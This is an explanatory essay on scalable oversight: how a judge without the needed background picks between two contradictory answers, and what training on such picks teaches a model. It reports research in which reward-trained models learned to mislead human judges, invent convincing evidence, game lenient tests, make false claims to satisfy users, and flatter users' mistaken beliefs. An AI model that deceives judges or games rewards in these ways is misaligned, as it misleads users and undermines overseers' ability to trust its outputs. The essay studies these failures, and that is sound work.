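# Judging two plausible, contradictory answers without the background to tell which is right

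## What is the judge being asked to decide?

Developers train many language models on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one chosen. This method depends on the judge being able to tell which answer is better. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei warned in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that training on human judgement can fail when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. Researchers have since run experiments with judges who face such tasks.

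Andreas Stuhlmüller, president and founder of the research organisation Ought, gave an example in a 2019 talk. In Ought's experiment, people playing the part of experts read a long Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a frozen mixture of wood pulp and water. The judge had never heard of the project and was not allowed to read the article. The judge saw two answers to the question of whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One was that it would not have worked because of fundamental problems with the approach. The other was that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

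Both answers are believable to someone who knows nothing about the project. It seems plausible that a ship made of ice would have fundamental problems, and also that wartime commanders would block an odd invention. The record supports the answer about fundamental problems. Tests showed that a pykrete ship would slowly sag unless a refrigeration plant kept it at −16 °C, and in December 1943 the project's own board concluded that the large version was impractical. But an expert arguing for the other answer could truthfully say that officers at the Admiralty had treated an earlier proposal for an ice island as a joke.

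The two answers contradict each other, and both sound right. The experts have the knowledge that would settle the question, but the judge has no independent reason to trust either of them. At most one answer can be true, and both could be false. For example, if the ship would have worked and the Navy dropped it only because longer-range aircraft had made it pointless, neither answer is right. The judge is therefore deciding only which answer is better, not whether either is true, and the choice doesn't show how good the winner is.

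The judge also has no obvious way to check which answer is right. Stuhlmüller explains why in Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. A decision's outcome can take years to appear and still be hard to interpret. The Habakkuk case has no outcome to check, because the builders got only as far as a 1,000-ton model on a lake in Alberta and nobody ever launched the full ship. Going over the experts' full reasoning doesn't work either, because people turn to experts who have more knowledge, context or time than they do, and the same gap keeps the judge from checking the work. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can at least ask how earlier patients fared or consult a second doctor she already trusts, but the Habakkuk judge can do neither.

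### Closed and open-ended tasks

Stuhlmüller placed the example within a wider distinction between closed and open-ended tasks. In a closed task, success is easy to check. For example, we can count territory to see who won a game of Go, or check whether a company's revenue went up or whether Bob paid for the book. In an open-ended task, working out what success means is a large part of the job. Designing a great board game is open-ended because someone has to decide what makes a game great. Finding a book that will help Bob is also open-ended because it depends on what he most needs help with.

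Closed tasks often serve as measurable stand-ins for open-ended ones. Ought gave the example of Facebook's news feed, which optimised for the time people spent on the page because time is measurable, unlike the feed's value to its readers.

The talk's main example of an open-ended question was whether a person who wears glasses should have laser eye surgery. One expert answers no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another answers yes, because the money and time the surgery saves over ten years will make up for its price. The right answer depends partly on medical facts and partly on how this person weighs risk against convenience, so there is no answer key.

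The Habakkuk question is easier than the surgery question because it has a right answer. Ought started with reading-comprehension questions of this sort for simplicity. In both cases, the judge faces two answers that look equally good. An experiment on questions like the Habakkuk one can measure how well a judge copes with ignorance. Ought left for later experiments the question of how a judge copes when the answer depends on what the asker wants.

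### From two experts to two samples

Stuhlmüller asked his audience to assume that the experts care only about the score the judge gives them. This score could be money for a human expert, and for a machine it is the reward, the number a model is trained to increase. He did not think the assumption would hold completely, but he wanted a scheme that relied on as few assumptions about the experts as possible, so that it would work for many kinds of experts.

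Ought approximated this with people. It told one expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the whole article, and it rewarded that expert for succeeding. It did not yet reward the honest expert for winning, and relied on participants to do the right thing.

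Then he moved from people to machines, supposing that the two answers are samples from a language model and that the judge's pick is the reward. A language model produces text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A sample is a whole answer drawn this way. Because the draws are random, the same model can answer yes to a question like Habakkuk in one sample and no in the next.

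Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The model produces an output, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. In Go the rules supply the score. For answers in prose, developers often get it from pairwise comparisons, since people tend to find it easier to choose between two answers than to give a single answer a consistent mark. A common recipe fits a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of picks. It gives each answer *x* a number *r(x)*, and the fit treats the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as

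1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal values of *r*, the judge is equally likely to pick either one, and if the gap is wide, the judge will almost certainly pick the answer with the higher value. The language model then trains to produce answers with a high *r*. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so if judges keep picking the story about the commanders, its *r* rises whatever their reasons were.

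The judge need not be a person. Ought used people throughout because in 2019 machine learning could not answer complex questions in ordinary language. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model on the verdicts of a smaller and less capable one. In their simplest set-up, the judge read a solution to a maths problem and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. That judge scored one solution at a time instead of choosing between two, but like the Habakkuk judge, it was assessing answers from a source better at the subject than it was.

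Ought made one of its two experts honest by design, so one of the two answers was always a good-faith attempt at the truth. There is no such guarantee when both answers are samples from the same model, trained on the same reward, and either may be wrong.

Research on judges in this position belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker supervisor can reliably supervise a more capable AI system. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term for the problem of making a limited amount of human oversight go far enough. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, redefined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The Habakkuk judge fits the later definition, since spending another hour on the same two answers would not help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety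 Research Priorities* (2026) includes AI systems as overseers and cautions that the common techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Hidden text and missing background

The Habakkuk judge is ignorant because Ought withheld an article. With the article and enough time to read it, the judge could close most of the gap with the experts. This set-up is called hidden text. In the missing background set-up, the judge lacks training or concepts in the field, which no single document could supply.

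Even a capable judge can miss an error when it cannot see the text an answer is based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looks up passages and answers questions from them. A user asked it for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and it replied that the passages did not allow an answer. A model judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge could also see the passages, it flagged the error, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a larger benchmark, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not close the gap, although the three differed in price by a factor of ten or more. These judges checked single answers, and many of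 the paper's other predictions failed, but this result is what one would expect, because a judge's skill cannot recover information it never received.

Physics problems show what missing background is like. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which two experts argued in front of a judge. The researchers first tried questions about a text that the judge could see only in short quotations, then settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because these depend on concepts that are unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. One problem asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing. A judge can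 read this short explanation and still not know whether the bubble makes it wrong, and an expert defending a wrong answer can insist that it does.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a related distinction for model judges, between evidence the judge isn't shown and facts outside its knowledge. It treats both as the same limit and proposes that the judge get what is missing by rerunning the code or looking up the current prescribing information. This seems right for a drug dosage but is less convincing for the ice cube, where a judge could consult the textbook and be no nearer to an answer.

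Experiments nevertheless began with hidden text, mainly because experimenters need to know the correct answer (the ground truth) to score the judge, and they can find it by reading the text. The text also gives both experts something they cannot dispute. Under the rules in Ought's *What we do and why*, nobody could lie about a quotation or its position. Such tests are also easy to repeat. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that repeatable settings are hard to devise, and that a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read became a common stand-in for expertise.

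When the judge lacks background, the experimenters may lack it too. Barnes and colleagues had this problem with a question about how slinkies behave. Videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. Several other promising questions turned out to be underspecified, so there was a reasonable case for an answer that was supposed to be wrong.

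People also differ in how little they know about a field. Bowman and colleagues tested people on exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge, and on questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes to answer. In each group of five, one participant working alone scored far higher than the other four, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the story questions. The researchers left both participants out of the results because they could no longer represent people who lack information the model has. The second case suggests that a time limit is an unreliable way to hide a text, though Ought's judges could not read the text at all.

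*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between the two kinds of ignorance. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies that most people know little about. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, or funded exploratory research into such flights and gave up on them as not viable. The researchers hid no document, but they told participants not to look anything up. Before hearing any argument, participants picked the true statement about half the time. One good encyclopaedia article would settle many of these questions, so they are closer to hidden text than to the ice cube. The researchers say they kept to verifiable claims because, without a known answer, they could have seen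 judges change their minds but not whether the change was an improvement.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) criticises the reliance on hidden text, calling a judge who sees only short quotations artificially limited. Kenton and colleagues expect future systems to differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and argue that experiments should include gaps like these as well as differences in what each side has read. They therefore added tasks in which the judge sees everything the experts see but is a weaker model. But these tasks also need an answer key, which limits how closely they can resemble the real problem. The 2026 study of debate training used mathematics because the answers can be checked, although it was aimed at tasks such as summarising long documents or open-ended research, which have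 no key. If they had one, developers would train on it directly and would not need the judge.

Ought planned to move gradually from questions about text the judge had not read to questions that require expertise the judge lacks. Its experts started with an article. Later they would have whole books, and then all of Google. A judge with enough time could in principle still read whatever these experts had read. Eventually Ought would turn to people with deep expertise that Google cannot supply, who are fluent in concepts a judge could not learn in any reasonable time. Success with an article about an ice ship would be encouraging, but it would leave open whether the same method lets someone who knows no physics choose between two physicists.

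## What does a model learn from a judge who cannot tell which answer is right?

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer of a contradictory pair with probability *p*, and the winner earns a reward of 1 while the loser earns 0. The correct answer then earns *p* on average and the wrong answer earns 1 − *p*. The difference between them is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

which is what the model gains, on average, by being right instead of wrong.

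At *p* = 0.5 the difference is zero, so correct answers earn no more than wrong ones, however many comparisons the developers gather. At *p* = 0.6 the difference is 0.2. A single comparison provides very little information, but over 100 comparisons the correct answer wins about 60 times, and a judge tossing a coin would do that well only about 3% of the time. The signal is weak but usable if developers can gather many comparisons. At *p* = 0.4 the difference is −0.2, so training favours the wrong answer, and more data makes the model choose it more reliably.

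An average can hide this last case. A judge who is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half is right 60% of the time overall. But the reward advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is 0.8 on the first half and −0.4 on the second. The second half is probably the harder one, where the model most needed help.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same three cases for training in which a checker passes or fails each output. Their analysis uses Youden's index *J*, the rate at which the checker passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. For a pairwise pick these rates are *p* and 1 − *p*, so *J* is again 2*p* − 1. If *w* is the share of a model's answers to a question that are wrong, it changes during training as

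d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*J* / *σ*) *w*² (1 − *w*)²,

where *η* sets the size of the training steps and *σ* is the spread of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly *J*, so the sign of *J* decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. The equation also shows that nothing happens if the model never gives a correct answer (*w* = 1), because there is nothing for the reward to reinforce.

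When *J* is positive, the checker's errors slow learning. Late in training, doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining wrong answers to a quarter if the checker is perfect, but only to half if it sometimes rejects correct answers. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

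### Adding persuasiveness

So far *p* has been a fixed property of the judge, but it also depends on how convincing the two answers are. A simple way to include this is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a pick divided by the probability of the opposite pick:

log-odds of picking A over B = *a* × (difference in correctness) + *b* × (difference in persuasiveness).

The reward-model formula from the previous section can be written with an answer's *r* split into two parts, correctness and persuasiveness. Correctness is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and persuasiveness can take any value.

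This example uses *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1, values chosen only for illustration. If the two answers are equally persuasive, the log-odds of picking the correct one are 0.2, so the judge picks it 55% of the time. If the wrong answer is 0.2 units more persuasive, the two answers are equally likely to win. If it is one unit more persuasive, the log-odds in its favour are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and it wins 69% of the time. For the correct answer, *p* is then 0.31, and being right is worth −0.38.

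A model in training can raise its reward by making its answers correct or by making them more persuasive. Being correct adds a fixed 0.2 to *r*, and on a hard question the model may be unable to get the answer right. Each additional unit of persuasiveness adds 1. Persuasiveness also decides every comparison in which both answers are right or both are wrong, so these pairs train the model to be persuasive without training it to be correct.

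Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how strongly training magnifies such a tilt. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements and normally penalises it for drifting too far from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

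Suppose a model starts out giving a plain correct answer 90% of the time (reward *r* = 0.2) and a persuasive wrong one 10% of the time (*r* = 1). The share of wrong answers rises to 20% at *β* = 1 and to 86% at *β* = 5. The judge and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the developers optimised harder in the second.

Persuasiveness does no harm if correct answers are easier to argue for, because a judge who rewards good arguments then rewards correct answers too. If every answer became equally persuasive, the small term for correctness would again decide the average pick, and being right would be worth 0.1. Persuasiveness does harm when wrong answers can be made more convincing than right ones. Training can also teach the model to hide the flaws that gave the judge some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which lowers *a*.

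### Random and systematic errors

A tired judge who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors. These errors don't depend on what the answers say, so over many comparisons they cancel out and leave the 2*p* − 1 signal. A judge who trusts any answer containing statistics makes a systematic error, which the model can trigger by including statistics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

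Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that had the right answers but made certain errors by design. Moderate random error slowed training, but the models ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker. The same happened when the checker rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format. The models stopped using the format and kept improving.

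Checkers that accepted certain wrong answers did lasting damage to accuracy. One passed any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 nearly every output earned the full reward, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with clean training. Another passed anything containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it, and their accuracy also stalled, although their arithmetic was mostly sound. When the word was "python", they learned to write something resembling a program, followed by invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. For the sum above, where the answer is 79.637, one output was −33.054.

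A model could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to what training will do, because training steers the model toward the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Rad and colleagues' rule still applies at each point in training, but *J* changes as the model's outputs change. In the logistic example, a judge who is right 55% of the time on evenly matched pairs is right only 31% of the time once the wrong answers are one unit more persuasive.

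The planted keywords were cruder than most human weaknesses, and a person would probably notice if every answer began with "Certainly". Developers can also collect new judgements on the trained model's outputs and use them to correct the habit. That helps only if somebody can recognise the habit as a flaw, which is harder when the flaw is a plausible false claim in a field the judges don't know.

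### Rewards from an automatic check

Some training avoids this kind of judge by having a program check the answers. For a maths problem with a known answer, the program can compare the model's final answer with the key. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, however well it is written. For code, the program can run tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

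Automatic checks also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were too lenient but still passed correct programs more often than wrong ones. As the theory predicts for *J* above zero, the wrong programs that passed did not become dominant during training. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that developers could have identified in advance. A key that checks only final answers will also pass a right number reached by flawed steps, which *Checking the Checkers* says should count as an error if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

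Shapira and colleagues distinguish between automatic checks and reward models that reward wrong answers. An automatic check that does this was badly specified and can be repaired, but a reward model may be accurately reproducing the raters' preferences, in which case there is no bug to find. Open-ended questions, such as the one about laser eye surgery, can't be checked automatically.

### Evidence from models trained on approval

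In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval teaches models to convince people of wrong answers. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which are small and dated by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

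The reading model's rewards came from a reward model, which the researchers had fitted in one version to people's verdicts on similar arguments and in the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

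People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The judges approved more of the outputs from after training, although those outputs were barely more correct.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
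|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, judges ended up wrong more often than right. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to avoid contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of test a person writes. One wrong program passed every test its judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a judge wrote.

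Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused most of the harm.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) tried to build on this work and reported serious problems in its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only the opening of the passage. GPT-4o, which the critics used as a check, judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. In the critics' reruns, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

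They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but something else in the original set-up helped make it worse. The critics repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They also found that about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut off before the end.

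The original team replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long article against every answer. They also said that many companies' training software still shortens long inputs.

The critics are persuasive that this was not ordinary training, and the numbers in the table are a poor estimate of what happens in a well-built system. But their main complaint makes the experiment more relevant to a judge like the one in the Habakkuk example. A reward model that never sees the passage can hardly reward correctness, so its *a* in the logistic formula is close to zero, which leaves persuasion to be learned. The match is imperfect, since Ought's experts had read the whole article and the model that wrote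 the answers here had read only the beginning of its passage. The people in the study, by contrast, had the passage or the code but lacked time.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied users who really did lack the information. In their simulated shop, an assistant could see some or all of a product's features, while the user could see only the price. The user wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the assistant's data for the cheapest product listed it as present, listed it as absent or left it out. They compared the model Llama-3-8b before and after training to maximise the user's immediate satisfaction.

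When the data did not list the feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. The rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the data showed that the feature was absent, and from 87.5% to 97.8% when the feature was present. The gap between these last two rates shrank from about 76 percentage points to 30, so a user could learn much less from a "yes" after training.

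Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims no longer tracked these estimates, so the model did not seem to have become confused about the products. More than 80% of responses now received the top satisfaction rating. Misleading statements that were literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, became more common and did more harm to users' choices. The figures for particular kinds of misleading language are less reliable than those for plain false claims about a feature, because a language model labelled the misleading statements and human raters agreed only weakly on what counted.

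This study comes closest to the hidden-text set-up, because the user could not check the claim and the assistant often could. But users rated their satisfaction, and a user may be happier to hear that the cheap phone has 5G than that it doesn't. Ignorance and the wish for good news both affected the ratings, and the design does not separate them. Users also saw only one answer, and a second that contradicted it might have made some of them suspicious.

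Shapira and colleagues studied another preference, for answers that agree with the user. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief the user has stated or implied. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average than those that corrected the mistake.

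They then drew several responses to each prompt from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement was rewarded, and less likely on prompts where correction was. The direction of the effect on each question follows the sign of 2*p* − 1. The same reward model therefore makes answers more truthful on most prompts and less truthful on a large minority. However, the researchers had instructed the model to produce the 64 agreeing responses. Without that instruction, a model might rarely produce any, and training would have little to amplify.

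The reason raters would prefer agreement is less clear. They may choose the response that feels more supportive even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's mistake and not know enough to see that the correction is right. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. Their results are therefore evidence of a reward that favours the wrong answer, but they don't show how much of it comes from missing knowledge.

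None of the three studies trained a model on choices between two contradictory answers made by people who lacked the background to judge them. Wen and colleagues' judges were short of time, Liang and colleagues' users were uninformed and had a reason to want a yes, and the sycophancy experiments used reward models fitted to the preferences of raters whose knowledge is unknown. In all three, though, optimising for approval moved the model towards whatever earned approval, even when that meant moving away from the truth.

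### Improving the pick

Developers who know about a particular bias can try to subtract it from the reward. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty for agreeing with the user when the user's belief is false. Applying that penalty requires knowing that the belief is false, which judges without the background cannot tell. Collecting more of their comparisons does not supply this knowledge, and a stronger training method moves the model further toward the answers they already favor. Training against a debate opponent is one attempt to penalize errors.

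Ought proposed factored evaluation to help the judge pick the right answer. Before choosing, the judge asks easier subquestions until the answers are simple enough to assess directly. If this raises *p*, the judge's chance of picking the right answer, from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of being right rises from 0 to 0.6, which gives an expert who cares only about the reward a reason to answer well. If *p* stays at 0.5, the expert has no such reason, however many subquestions the judge asks.

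## How well do judges choose without help, and what do they go by?

A correct answer is worth 2*p* − 1 to the model, where *p* is the judge's chance of choosing it, so the judge's accuracy without help matters a lot. People who see only two claims about an unfamiliar subject choose correctly about half the time. Science exam questions provide more detail because people with and without the background have attempted the same ones.

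In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a well-known set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People with PhD-level expertise in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the notes to a program that runs the test on models. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

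We can use these scores to estimate how often people would choose correctly between two answers. Suppose people know the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guess evenly among the four options on the rest. For the non-experts, *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.34, which gives *k* = 0.12. With only two options, they would be right on that 12% and on half of the remaining 88%, or 56% of the time. The same calculation gives the experts 77%. The right answer would then be chosen more often than the wrong one by 12 percentage points when a non-expert judges and by 53 when an expert does. Real non-experts could do worse, since the estimate assumes that no wrong option attracts more than its share of guesses.

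Even with web access, non-experts scored only nine points above chance on GPQA. A search engine should have helped more if they had only needed to read an article, as the Habakkuk judge did, so GPQA is a test of missing background knowledge.

These questions are no longer hard for models. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports scores of 96.0% for that model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores have bunched near the maximum (*GPQA Diamond*). The comparison between people and models is approximate, because Artificial Analysis attributes both human scores to the subset while Inspect Evals attributes the experts' 65% to the full set. But the non-experts scored so much lower that they would now be judging answers from models much better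 at the questions than they are.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can judge answers to questions it gets wrong itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease would appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 corrected maths and reasoning questions from an older test and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Three people marked each answer, counting it as wrong if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

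Five of the models then acted as judges. Each judge saw pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The researchers measured agreement with the human markers using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount that chance alone would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both verdicts are equally common and the judge never declares a tie, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ equals 2*p* − 1. This equation is only approximate here because the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the judge changed its pick.

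The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong. A reference is an answer the judge receives as a guide to marking.

| Judge | Right itself, no reference | Wrong itself, no reference | Wrong itself, own answer as reference | Wrong itself, expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
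| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's scores without a reference correspond to picking the right answer about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on those it couldn't. Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

With an expert's answer to compare against, most of the judges did nearly as well on the questions they got wrong unaided as on the ones they got right, or better. They could follow the answers well enough to mark them but didn't know what the right answer was, so difficulty in marking doesn't explain their mistakes.

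The reference has to be correct, but it need not come from a person. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, overall agreement was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. With deliberately wrong references, agreement fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 that judges reached without a reference. This explains why GPT-4o did worse when it used its own wrong answer as a guide. The older test had the same problem, because GPT-4 had written its 40 reference answers and 15 of them were wrong or badly reasoned.

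Developers have no such references for the questions that need a judge. The figures may also overstate how well judges choose between two samples from one model, because Krumdick and colleagues took the two answers in each pair from different models, and they note that large differences in quality can make such pairs relatively easy to judge. The judges are now old, and a current model could probably answer more of the finance questions, but there would still be questions it couldn't answer.

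### Choosing between people instead of answers

A judge who cannot assess the answers might be able to assess their sources. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject that she is confident enough to use, and she lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman identified five kinds of evidence she might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

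Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. He argued that some claims become easier to check with time, so a novice who can't tell whether an expert is right today may be able to tell later. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a repaired machine works. When there are thousands of possible answers, as with the medicines a doctor might prescribe, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. The novice can then also trust people whom a proven expert has trained or recommends.

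Comparing track records works for two surgeons if the novice can find out how their patients did, but a juror can't look up the records of the expert witnesses she hears. It fails for two samples from one model, because they have the same track record. The record can even mislead. Suppose a model always answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and answers the other ten correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 95%, but two of its samples will contradict each other only on those ten questions, where each sample is right only half the time.

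A judge could instead record how often each type of answer turns out to be right. If answers that show their calculations have usually been right, she has a reason to prefer the answer that shows them. But once the model is rewarded when she picks its answer, it can learn to imitate this sign of correctness too.

Appraisals of competence include degrees, professional accreditation and ratings by other specialists. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. These appraisals can distinguish a cardiologist from someone who has only read about hearts, but they can't distinguish two samples from the same source, which have the same credentials. An outside reviewer could rate the two answers instead, but that reviewer would be a second judge who would also need to know the subject.

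Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice who knows who funded each report has a reason to trust one over another, unless both experts have something to gain. Two answers sampled from the same model come from the same training and reward, so the judge cannot choose between them by comparing interests. Ought's honest and deceptive experts did have different interests, but the judge did not know which was which.

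Even when the experts are human, philosophers disagree about how far this approach can go. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. Goldman also called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed" and said that novices' situations are often daunting.

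### What the arguments can tell a novice

The experts' arguments are the only evidence that always comes with the answers. Goldman distinguished between esoteric statements, whose truth only an expert can assess, and exoteric ones, which the novice may be able to check. In the ice-cube problem, the statement that ice floats is exoteric, while the statement that the air bubble makes no difference to the water level is esoteric, at least for this judge. An expert's argument usually consists mostly of esoteric statements. Even if the novice accepts them all, she may not be able to tell how strongly they support the conclusion.

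Goldman suggested that a novice could learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other leaves the first expert's points unanswered, that is some evidence that the first expert knows more and so is more likely to be right, even though the novice cannot tell whether the answers are correct. Goldman added that quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

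In this reasoning, the novice infers greater expertise from a better performance, and then infers a greater chance of being right from that expertise. The first inference fails for two samples from one model, because neither has more expertise behind it. One sample might argue better by chance or because its conclusion is easier to make convincing. The second reason helps the judge only if true conclusions are generally easier to argue for, which is the assumption behind debate. Separate samples also don't reply to each other, so the judge can't see which one has unanswered points unless someone arranges an exchange.

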